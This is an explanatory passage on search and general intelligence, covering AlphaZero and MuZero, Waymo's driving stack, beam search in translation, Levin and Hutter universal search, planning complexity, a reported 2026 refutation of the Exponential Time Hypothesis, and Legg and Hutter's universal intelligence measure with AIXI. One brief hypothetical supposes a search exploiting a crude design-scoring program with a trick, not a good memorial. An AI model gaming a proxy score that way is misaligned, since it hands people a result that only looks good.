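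In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player beat it within the first day of training. After 40 days and 29 million games, a larger AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

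The larger version still depended heavily on search while it played. With search, it reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The same network choosing moves without any search scored 3,055. By the standard Elo formula, a player that far behind wins about one game in 200,000. (A later section discusses networks that play strong chess without explicit search.)

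AlphaGo Zero exploited two facts about Go. Its positions are equivalent under rotation and reflection, so each one could serve as eight training examples, and its games always end in a win or a loss. Neither is true of chess, in which pawns move only forward and many games are draws. AlphaZero dropped both assumptions. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same algorithm and network architecture for all three games. They changed only the amount of random exploration and the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

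Training AlphaZero took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. It was this fast only because 5,000 specialised processors were generating games at the same time. AlphaZero then won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program with the same general design as Deep Blue. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the champion shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero at Go.

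AlphaZero did so with much less searching, examining 60,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that its network made up the difference by directing the search towards the most promising lines. These figures show how selective the search had become, but they don't measure total computation, because the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware.

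AlphaZero still needed people to give it the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), an earlier version of the work by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, explains that the program used them to work out the position after each imagined move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. The rules also shaped the network's input and output. There was an output for each of 4,672 possible moves in chess, 11,259 in shogi and 362 in Go (one for each point on the board and one for passing).

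MuZero replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the model's three functions. The first turns the observations so far into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes this state and an imagined action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The third takes an internal state and estimates the best moves and the eventual outcome. The search can therefore look ahead through a sequence of imagined actions without consulting the real game.

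Training adjusts the three functions together so that their predictions of rewards, outcomes and move choices, up to five steps ahead, match what the game and the search produced. MuZero models only what helps it choose actions, so its internal state does not have to contain enough information to redraw the board. This is a much smaller task than predicting everything on the screen.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games, where its median score was about 20 times that of the human testers. It beat the best previous learning program in 42 of the 57.

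Search also helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari games. In Go, it kept improving when search time was raised to ten seconds per move, although it had trained with a tenth of a second. In the Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations. MuZero already played well there with a single simulation, which means choosing moves from the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's learned model was less accurate for Atari, and that the policy network had already learned much of what search could add.

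It is a slight exaggeration to say that MuZero learned without the rules. It did not need them to look ahead, but the games it played in training followed them. It also received the list of legal moves at the current position and the final result of each game. Its designers chose the objective and the possible actions before training began.

### Driving: a robotaxi

Driving has no complete rulebook or final score, and other people share the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. According to Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, they had driven more than 170 million miles this way by the end of 2025.

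A summary of a Waymo talk by AI Engineer (2025) divides driving into perception, prediction and planning. When a cyclist approaches a parked van, perception locates the cyclist, the van and the edges of the lane. Prediction estimates how likely the cyclist is to swing out around the van. Planning chooses the steering and speed, perhaps slowing down to leave room. Prediction acts as the car's world model. It is harder than applying the rules of chess because the cyclist could do several things and, unlike a chess opponent, isn't trying to make the car lose.

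Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the networks that do this. A fast component locates the objects around the car by combining data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A second component works from camera images, and Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to help with rare situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this component can signal that the car should take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A third network, the decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories, or paths for the car to follow over time. Separate software checks the trajectories before the car acts on them.

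This is a form of search in which a network proposes paths and a second process tests them. Unlike the delivery robot's search, it isn't exhaustive, because the network has learned to propose sensible paths. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, treats a trajectory as a sentence made of small "motion words", so that a network much like a language model can generate it. He also reports in his slides that such models do better when they use more computation while running.

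The split between what designers specify and what the system learns is less obvious in driving than in Go. In early self-driving systems, programmers decided what to record about each object, such as a car's speed and whether its indicator was on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo's networks now learn what to record. During training, error signals travel back from the decoder through the other two components, which learn to pass on whatever helps the decoder choose well. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the newsletter that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs. The designers have kept the components separate partly so that they can test each one, for example by checking whether the first has found every object in a scene.

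The objective is also partly learned. Waymo trains its cars to drive safely, comfortably and within the law, but nobody has written down how much braking is worth a slightly lower risk. A network called the Critic flags poor driving in records of real trips, and Waymo uses better alternatives as training examples. Waymo also trains the software in simulation, using rewards and penalties. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that his company moved away from hand-written components in its driving software because "codifying human values was really difficult".

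Simulation exposes the software to dangerous situations without endangering anyone. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a model that generates realistic camera and lidar data of such situations, including a car coming the wrong way down the road. The simulator predicts the consequences of actions, so it is also a world model, but Waymo uses it to prepare the software for the road. Much of the exploration happens in training, which stores the results as quick responses and so saves time on the road, as Alice's memorised routes do. Waymo also trains large networks first, then smaller ones that imitate them, because the large ones are too slow for a car.

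Maps and a fixed operating area limit where the taxis can go. Before opening an area, Waymo usually makes a detailed map of its lanes, kerbs, signs and crossings. This means the car doesn't have to work out the layout from its sensors alone, although it must still detect changes caused by roadworks. A passenger can choose any permitted destination within the area, so the car is retargetable in the same limited way as the delivery robot.

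Waymo's service area grows in stages, as it did in San Diego. Waymo received permission to offer rides there in August 2026 (Campbell, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026). In September it began admitting members of the public, which brought the service to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It opened the service to anyone with the app on 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). In November, The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026) reported that the service area had grown by 80% and now included La Jolla, Clairemont and University City.

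The edge of the service area is therefore a poor measure of what the software can do, because it also depends on permits, maps, the number of cars and how much safety evidence Waymo has collected. Understanding AI judged that the system seemed able to handle new cities, and Waymo's expansion in 2026 supports that view. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that these additions came within about a week.

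Even a car that could drive in every city in the world would still only be able to drive. In the philosophers' example from the opening section, a chessboard is placed in front of the car's camera. The component trained with Gemini might well recognise the board, and might even have learned something about chess, but the decoder produces only trajectories and traffic predictions, so it cannot output a chess move. A system with broad knowledge can still be narrow if its designers built it to use that knowledge for only one task.

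### Translation: an encoder and a decoder

For several years, the standard translation program was a neural network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent its words in context. The decoder uses these to produce the translation one word at a time, or one piece of a word. At each step it gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the source sentence x and on the words y it has already produced. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

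P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

To train a translation network, people supply pairs of sentences that have the same meaning in two languages. The network is given the source sentence and the first few words of the human translation, and training adjusts its parameters to make the next word more probable. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained an early system of this kind on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. Its action space was its output vocabulary of 80,000 words.

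A translation program that chooses from 80,000 words at each step has about 10⁹⁸ possible 20-word outputs, too many to compare. Always taking the most probable next word is fast, but a probable first word can lead to a poor sentence. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial translations at once.

The French sentence "Il me manque" means "I miss him", although its first word means "he". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decoder gives "He" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "I" 0.4. The most probable next word is "misses" after "He", with 0.5, and "miss" after "I", with 0.9. The last word, "me" or "him", has a probability of 0.9 in either case. A program that always takes the most probable next word produces "He misses me", which scores 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27 and reverses the meaning. A beam search that keeps two candidates retains both openings. After the second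 word, "I miss" scores 0.36 and "He misses" 0.30, and the search ends with "I miss him", which scores 0.324.

Small beams are often enough. Sutskever and colleagues got most of the benefit with a beam of two. A much wider search can make translations worse. In 2019 Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne searched one English-to-German system exhaustively enough to find its most probable output for each test sentence. For more than half of the sentences, that output was empty. Every extra word multiplies the score by a number below one, and the network had not learned to give empty translations a low enough probability to compensate. This fault in the objective had been hard to see because the usual search failed to find the best-scoring outputs.

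The search in a translation program looks ahead only within the sentence. The decoder can predict which words are likely to follow "I miss", but it has no model of what a reader will do after reading them. Writing "eleven" instead of "one" in the translation of a medicine label could poison someone, yet the program compares only the probabilities of the words. This is a reasonable design, since people usually want an accurate translation and the consequences are theirs to judge. But nobody could tell such a program to word a warning so that fewer people overdose, because its objective can refer only to words.

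### General methods and narrow systems

Chess, Go, driving and translation systems all search, yet all are narrow, so search alone does not make a system general. Deep Blue searched faster than almost any earlier program, but its model, like the delivery robot's, covered a single subject, so the extra speed only improved its chess.

AlphaZero is harder to call narrow, because one method learned three games. *If Anyone Builds It* takes the progress from Deep Blue to AlphaGo's algorithms as a sign that generality comes in degrees. That is right about the algorithms but not about the programs they produced, since Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play*, a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The chess network cannot even take a Go board as input, because it takes a stack of 119 grids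 of 8 by 8 squares, while Go needs 17 grids of 19 by 19. Its 4,672 outputs also stand for chess moves.

AlphaZero also trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters, so the 44 million games of chess it played against itself did not shorten its training at shogi. A person who plays chess well, though, has a head start at shogi, because the two games share ideas such as checkmate and sacrificing a piece for an attack. In terms of the three readings of "general", the method could learn several tasks, but each trained network could perform only the one it was trained on.

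The method was also limited to tasks with a clear result that a computer could repeat millions of times. Someone playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. Waymo can't learn to drive through millions of real crashes, which is one reason it invests so much in simulation. MuZero applies to more tasks than AlphaZero, but Schrittwieser and colleagues note that it does not directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

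People also did much of the work that makes the method look general. They chose each game, wrote the software that enforced its rules, decided what the inputs and outputs would represent and started the training. If these people count as part of the system, the system is very general, but most of the generality comes from them. People also supply much of the generality of the encoder-decoder, which can learn to summarise text instead of translating it if somebody trains it on different pairs, and of the language-model techniques that Vanhoucke applies to traffic.

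These examples don't prove that a single trained network must be narrow. DeepMind chose to train separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, so its results don't show whether one network could have learned all three. A later section compares specialized systems with general-purpose models, which use one network for many tasks.

The table lists the parts of each system and whether designers or training fixed them.

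| System | Objective | World model | Action space | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (chess) | Win; designers also wrote the evaluation | Rules of chess, from designers | Legal moves, from designers | Alpha-beta, from designers |
| AlphaZero (Go) | Win, from designers; evaluation from training | Rules of Go, from designers; MuZero learned its model in training | 362 moves, from designers | Tree search, from designers; guidance from training |
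| Waymo (driving) | Safe, comfortable, lawful trips, from designers; finer trade-offs from training | Predictions of traffic, from training, plus maps | Trajectories, from designers | Proposals from training; checks from designers |
| Encoder-decoder (translation) | Match human translations, from designers | Likely next words, from training; nothing about their effects | Vocabulary, from designers | Beam search, from designers; scores from training |

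## Solving any problem by trying every program

AlphaZero could learn a game only after people had set it up. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a method that needs much less from its user, just a quick way to check answers. The method, called universal search, runs every possible program until one produces an answer that passes the check. It is a literal version of solving "any problem given enough time".

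### Levin's universal search

Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Anyone who can multiply can check that 83 and 97 are a solution, even without knowing how to find them. Mathematicians call this an inversion problem, where we are given x and a function g that is quick to compute, and have to find a y for which g(y) = x.

A program is a string of bits, so a computer can list all programs in order of length. But it can't run the first one to the end before starting the second, because the first may never stop. Levin solved this by dividing the computer's time among all the programs. A program of length l gets a share of 2⁻ˡ, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time and an 11-bit program gets half as much.

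These shares never add up to more than the whole, as long as no program is the beginning of a longer one. To see why, imagine tossing a coin forever and writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance that the result begins with a particular program of l bits is 2⁻ˡ. No result can begin with two different programs, so the chances add up to at most 1.

A real computer has to take turns running the programs. Schaul and Schmidhuber set out the usual schedule in *Towards Practical Universal Search*. In phase i, the computer runs every program of up to i bits, and limits a program of length l to 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps. In phase 12, each 10-bit program gets four steps and each 12-bit program gets one. In phase 13, these limits double and each 13-bit program gets one step. The search stops as soon as any program's answer passes the check.

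Suppose that some program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It will succeed no later than the first phase that allows it t steps. The previous phase allowed it fewer than t, so that phase lasted less than 2ˡ × t steps in total, and the successful one lasts less than twice that. All the earlier phases together take less time than the successful one, because each phase lasts twice as long as the one before. The whole search therefore takes less than 4 × 2ˡ × t steps. Chedid's *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a similar proof by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, with 2 in place of 4.

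The factor 2ˡ depends on the length of the solver, not the size of the problem. If a program exists that factorises n-digit numbers in n³ steps, Levin's search also takes time proportional to n³, even if nobody has discovered that program. Trying every possible answer has no such guarantee, since each extra bit in the answer doubles the number of candidates.

But the factor is enormous for all but the shortest programs. If the solver runs in one second and is 20 bits long, universal search takes about 2²⁰ seconds, or 12 days. If the solver is 50 bits long, the search takes about 36 million years. At 100 bits, the length of about twelve characters of text, it takes about 4 × 10²² years, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe.

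### Making the right program shorter

One remedy is to use a programming language in which useful programs have short codes. Schaul and Schmidhuber tried this on logic puzzles with two existing solvers. One was fast when a puzzle had a solution but ran forever when it had none, while the other was slower but handled both cases. They gave both solvers very short codes, so the search was never more than three times slower than the better of the two. However, their language could express nothing except these two solvers. Schaul and Schmidhuber describe an unavoidable trade-off in which a more general language means a bigger slowdown.

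Another remedy is to learn from earlier problems. Chedid describes Solomonoff's 1985 proposal to do this, which followed from his observation that people don't start from scratch each time. A new solver that can refer to old solutions instead of spelling them out is much shorter, and each bit removed halves the search time. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004) reused solutions in this way and sped up universal search a thousandfold, equivalent to shortening the solver by 10 bits. It learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 30 discs, a puzzle that takes more than a billion moves.

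*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) turned this idea into a theorem, in which the greatest possible speed-up from past data is a factor of 2ᴵ, where I is the number of bits of information that the data shares with the solution. If experience supplied 80 of the 100 bits in the last example, the wait would fall from 4 × 10²² years to 12 days. When answers can be checked reliably, a solver can therefore find the right one eventually without learning, but it needs learning to find it soon.

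### Hutter's algorithm for all well-defined problems

Levin's search multiplies the running time by a huge factor, and it works well only if checking an answer is quick. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) removed both drawbacks, at least in theory. His algorithm needs a formal specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that gives the right answers. It then searches for a faster program and a proof that this program is correct.

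The algorithm runs three processes at once:

- With 10% of the time, it writes out every possible proof in a formal system of logic. Some of these prove that a certain program always gives the same answer as the specification and never exceeds a certain time limit. The algorithm puts each such program on a list.
- With another 10%, it calculates the time limits of the listed programs for the input at hand, and notes which program has the lowest.
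- With the remaining 80%, it runs the program that currently has the lowest limit, first for 1 step, then from the beginning for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on. When a program finishes, the algorithm prints its answer and stops.

Hutter proved that for any program p with such a proof, the total time on an input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time limit of p, and d and c do not depend on x.

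The 5 comes from the repeated restarts and the 80% share. Each run is twice as long as the last, so the first one long enough for p may take up to twice p's time limit. The earlier runs together take about as long again, so all the runs take at most four times the limit. Since this process gets only 80% of the computer's time, the total is at most 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 times the limit.

On large enough inputs, then, a single algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the best program that anyone could prove correct and fast, provided the program's time limit is quick to calculate. But c covers the time needed to find the proof, and Hutter's bound on it grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, the bound is more than 10³⁰² steps, and formal proofs about useful programs are much longer. The other constant, d, grows exponentially with the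 combined length of the program and the formula for its time limit, and Hutter calls the bounds on both constants "tremendous".

His example was multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes about 2n³ operations, and in 2002 mathematicians already knew faster methods for very large n, including one that takes time proportional to n²·⁸¹. Hutter pointed out that if an even faster method existed, his algorithm would automatically match it, apart from the constants. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released a method whose exponent is as close to 2.25 as one likes, with a computer-checked proof. Hutter's algorithm had therefore been that fast since 2002 without anyone knowing it, but only for unimaginably large matrices, so it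 could not have helped anyone multiply matrices sooner.

### What computing time can't supply

Some well-defined questions have no general method of solution. In 1936 Alan Turing proved this for the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always answer correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H answers yes and stopping if H answers no. When D is given its own text, it stops exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

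Running a program for long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but no amount of waiting will show that it never stops. Universal search has the same weakness when a problem has no solution. If someone asked it for two factors of 8,053 greater than 1, it would run forever, because 8,053 is prime, and the user would never know whether an answer was still coming.

Planning can be undecidable too. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) cites David Chapman's proof that no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. Later work showed that this happens only if the number of objects is unlimited. The delivery robot can avoid this difficulty because it has a finite number of corners to consider.

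Many other questions have no precise check. No formula determines whether a war memorial is fitting, and Hutter says his theorem does not help with "poorly specified problems". A town could substitute a rough test, such as a score from a program that rates designs. But universal search would return the first design that passed, and since it favours short, fast programs, it might well find a simple trick for getting a high score instead of a good memorial.

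Policies are also harder to check when a task has random outcomes. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that Levin's search assumes policies can be verified quickly, and adapts the search to such tasks. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, the poor policy of always guessing 2 wins a quarter of the time, so one win is little evidence that a policy is good. The search therefore has to test each policy over many turns.

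Other problems require facts about the world. If the delivery robot needs to know whether the bridge is open this morning, some programs will print "open" and others "closed", and no calculation can determine which is right, so somebody has to look. A player needs to see about 9,600 tosses to estimate a coin's bias to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however fast their computer is.

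Achille and Soatto restrict their theory to problems with a known check, and acknowledge that most real problems also involve learning from data. One could reply that "enough time" includes time for experiments. But experiments take place at the speed of the world, and some allow only one attempt. If the robot flattens its battery on a blocked street, extra computing time won't deliver the parcel. (AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed for unknown environments, is the subject of the next section.)

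### Planning problems that take too long

A problem may take too long to solve even with a complete specification, a reliable check and all the facts. Bylander studied a very simple form of planning that uses STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s. The world consists of a finite list of conditions, each true or false, and the planner has complete information about them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which it always produces.

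Bylander proved that determining whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input size n, like n² or n³ instead of 2ⁿ. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

Planning needs so little memory because of a trick like the robot's halfway corner. With 20 conditions there are 2²⁰ possible states of the world, about a million, and a plan may have to pass through nearly all of them. To find out whether a plan leads from one state to another, the planner tries every state as a halfway point and repeats the test on each half. After 20 halvings, it only has to check whether a single action leads from one state to the next. The planner never stores more than about 20 halfway points at once,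 but in the worst case it makes more than 10¹²⁶ checks. Keeping a list of all million states would be much quicker, but with 100 conditions the list would have about 10³⁰ entries.

Sometimes the plan itself is too long to carry out. The shortest solution to the Towers of Hanoi with 64 discs has 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, which would take about 585 billion years at one move a second. A better planner might find these moves more easily, but it could not reduce their number.

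Planning is easy only under severe restrictions. Bylander found a fast method for problems in which each action has only positive preconditions and changes one condition. One version of the blocks world fits this description, and the planner can solve it by unstacking everything and then building the required towers. Problems in which actions have no preconditions are also easy, and Bylander thought they were the only one of his easy cases that means-ends analysis, the method used by the General Problem Solver, could readily handle.

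Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that planning remains PSPACE-complete when each action has two preconditions and one effect, but nobody knows exactly how hard it is when each action has one of each. For that unresolved case, they used a two-week computer calculation to show that with six conditions, the shortest plan never needs more than 39 actions.

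Bylander described his results as "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". But they concern the worst case, and he accepted that heuristic methods are valid when it is enough to solve most problems or find approximate answers. Planning a trip to the shops, for example, is usually not a worst case. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, although nearly all experts expect that they do.

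### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether the two are equal, known as the P versus NP question, is also unsolved. If they are, Levin's search already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time whenever solutions exist, though its constant factor could make it too slow to be useful.

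The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is something like "a or b or not c". There are 2ⁿ choices to try. By 2026 researchers had reduced the time to about 1.307ⁿ, which is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. If ETH is true, better algorithms can slow the exponential growth but can't eliminate it.

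In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that an AI model had found. The model behind Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) found its core algorithm with no human input. Fortnow gives the details of OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the algorithm takes 2ᴱ steps, where E is at most proportional to

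n × log log n / √(log n).

E grows more slowly than n, so for any c above zero, the algorithm needs fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps once n is large enough. But n has to be very large. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, E equals n at 65,536 variables and doesn't fall to half of n until about 10⁷⁷ variables. Using the settings in OpenAI's paper, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the methods that practical solvers already use.

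The refutation mainly changes what researchers can claim about other problems. Suppose someone wants to find k people in a group of n who all know each other. Checking every set of k people takes about nᵏ steps, and ETH implied that no method could do substantially better. That may still be true, but the argument for it no longer holds. The same applies to many other conclusions that relied on ETH or its stronger version, which was also refuted.

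Computational Complexity also explains that the algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The algorithm also does not settle P versus NP, since 2ᴱ still grows faster than any polynomial. Bylander's results still hold because they did not depend on ETH.

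### Why the guarantee is cheap

Universal search takes about ten lines of pseudocode, and it eventually solves any problem that has a solution that can be checked. Anyone who defines general intelligence as the ability to solve any problem given enough time must therefore either count this program as generally intelligent or add a condition to the definition.

The definition excludes some systems, such as Deep Blue, which couldn't write a program to factorise a number however much time it had. But it can't rank the systems that pass. Achille and Soatto prove that any two universal solvers are within a constant factor of each other on every task. If we ignore that constant, all universal solvers are equally good, even if one takes a second and another takes 4 × 10²² years.

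Legg and Hutter, who made the same point about exhaustive search, hold that intelligence lies in learning and adapting as quickly as the problem allows. Achille and Soatto similarly propose measuring success per unit of time or computation. They warn that a model with enough computing power and a reliable check could become a "savant", which gets every answer by brute force without learning anything it could use elsewhere. Bylander goes further and argues that no theory requiring intractable computation can explain intelligence, because no intelligent creature has time to carry out the computation.

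Bylander's argument is a good reason not to treat universal search as a description of how minds work, but the theory is still a useful baseline. If a system finds a 100-bit solver in a day, we can use the mathematics of universal search to estimate roughly how much relevant knowledge it must have started with or acquired. Anthropic's model found its 3-SAT algorithm while producing 14 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write. A program that listed every possible proof would also have found one, because a computer-checked proof exists, but the search would have taken longer than the remaining lifetime of the stars.

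## AIXI and a formal measure of general intelligence

Universal search needs a complete description of the problem and a way to check answers. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has neither, and must learn what earns reward as it acts. In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that earns as much reward as possible on average across every environment a computer could simulate. He and Shane Legg later used an agent's average reward across these environments as a measure of its intelligence.

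### Complexity and the weight 2⁻ᴷ

There are infinitely many such environments, so the average can't weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When a test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone continues with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58.

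Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" precise. The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a short loop can print them. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a high one, because there are far more possible results than short programs. Of the strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

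The complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The environment can involve chance, as the Two Coins Game does, if a program can calculate the probabilities. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it, as each extra bit halves a program's share of computing time in Levin's universal search.

A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine a complex world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They still weight environments by complexity, because an agent that applies Occam's razor chooses between explanations of the world, and the right explanation can be complicated even when the best policy is trivial.

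The universal intelligence of a policy π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers all computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. Something has to determine how much early rewards count against late ones, which was the difficulty with the quick agent and the explorer in the opening section. A common method is to shrink the value of a reward by a fixed percentage for every turn of delay. But an agent that does this at 5% a turn hardly plans beyond 20 turns, and some tasks need more. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Each environment then sets its own timetable, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

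### From random actions to looking ahead

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but Legg and Hutter could rank some simple agents by comparing the patterns each can exploit. An agent that acts at random scores low because it earns much reward only where almost any behaviour is rewarded. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it does well only at chess, an environment with little weight in the measure, and fails to exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere.

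A simple table learner does better than either. It records the average reward that followed each pair of observation and action. 90% of the time, it takes the action with the highest average for the current observation, and otherwise it takes a random action. Almost every environment has some regularity that such a table can capture.

However, the table learner fails in a game that rewards the agent for switching between "up" and "down", because the table doesn't record the previous action. An agent whose table covers the last two turns can learn to alternate. It can also learn everything the first agent could, so its score is higher.

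Both agents do badly at a game with a playground slide. On turn k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 1/2ᵏ⁺⁴, climbing the ladder gives nothing, and sliding down on the turn after climbing gives 1/2ᵏ. Over the first two turns, resting gives 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64, while climbing and then sliding gives 0 + 1/4 = 16/64. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb. Legg and Hutter's next agent adds its estimates of the next two rewards, so it climbs. It is the first of these agents to plan, using its table as a world model. It would still fail if the ladder took two turns to climb.

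A toy case shows how the weights produce these rankings. Suppose there are only three environments, and the third is chess.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess specialist earns | Weak learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 bits | about 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | about 0.001 | 0.1875 |

The weak learner scores almost 200 times as much as a perfect chess player, although it is mediocre at two simple games and hopeless at chess. This is a reasonable ranking of generality, since the chess player can't even learn which of two buttons gives a reward. But the weights fall very steeply with complexity. If the learner improved by one percentage point in the first environment, it would gain 0.0025, more than perfect chess adds. Chess would also need a description longer than 10 bits. If its rules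 took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add about 10⁻³⁰¹.

Driving, medicine and most other things people want from an intelligent system are also complex, so they barely affect the score. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high Υ must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. This is true only of scores extremely close to the maximum, because failing completely in a 1,000-bit environment lowers the score so little. Legg and Hutter aren't sure how a person would score. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses, so a person might not score far above some learning algorithms.

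Other critics question the sum itself. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the sum assumes we can compare performance in different environments and add it up on one scale. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The next section examines what might justify a preference for simplicity.

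The measure also ignores computing time, unlike Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization". Legg and Hutter consider resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the person. But the measure does favor agents that learn from less experience, since slow learners miss early rewards.

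### AIXI's action rule

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Υ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action on turn k in one line:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The rule is easiest to read from the right:

- Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) covers every program q that could be the world. A program counts only if, with the agent's actions as input, it outputs exactly what the agent has observed so far, followed by the particular future under consideration. ℓ(q) is the program's length, so short programs count for more.
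- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward in that future, from the current turn to the last turn of the agent's life, m.
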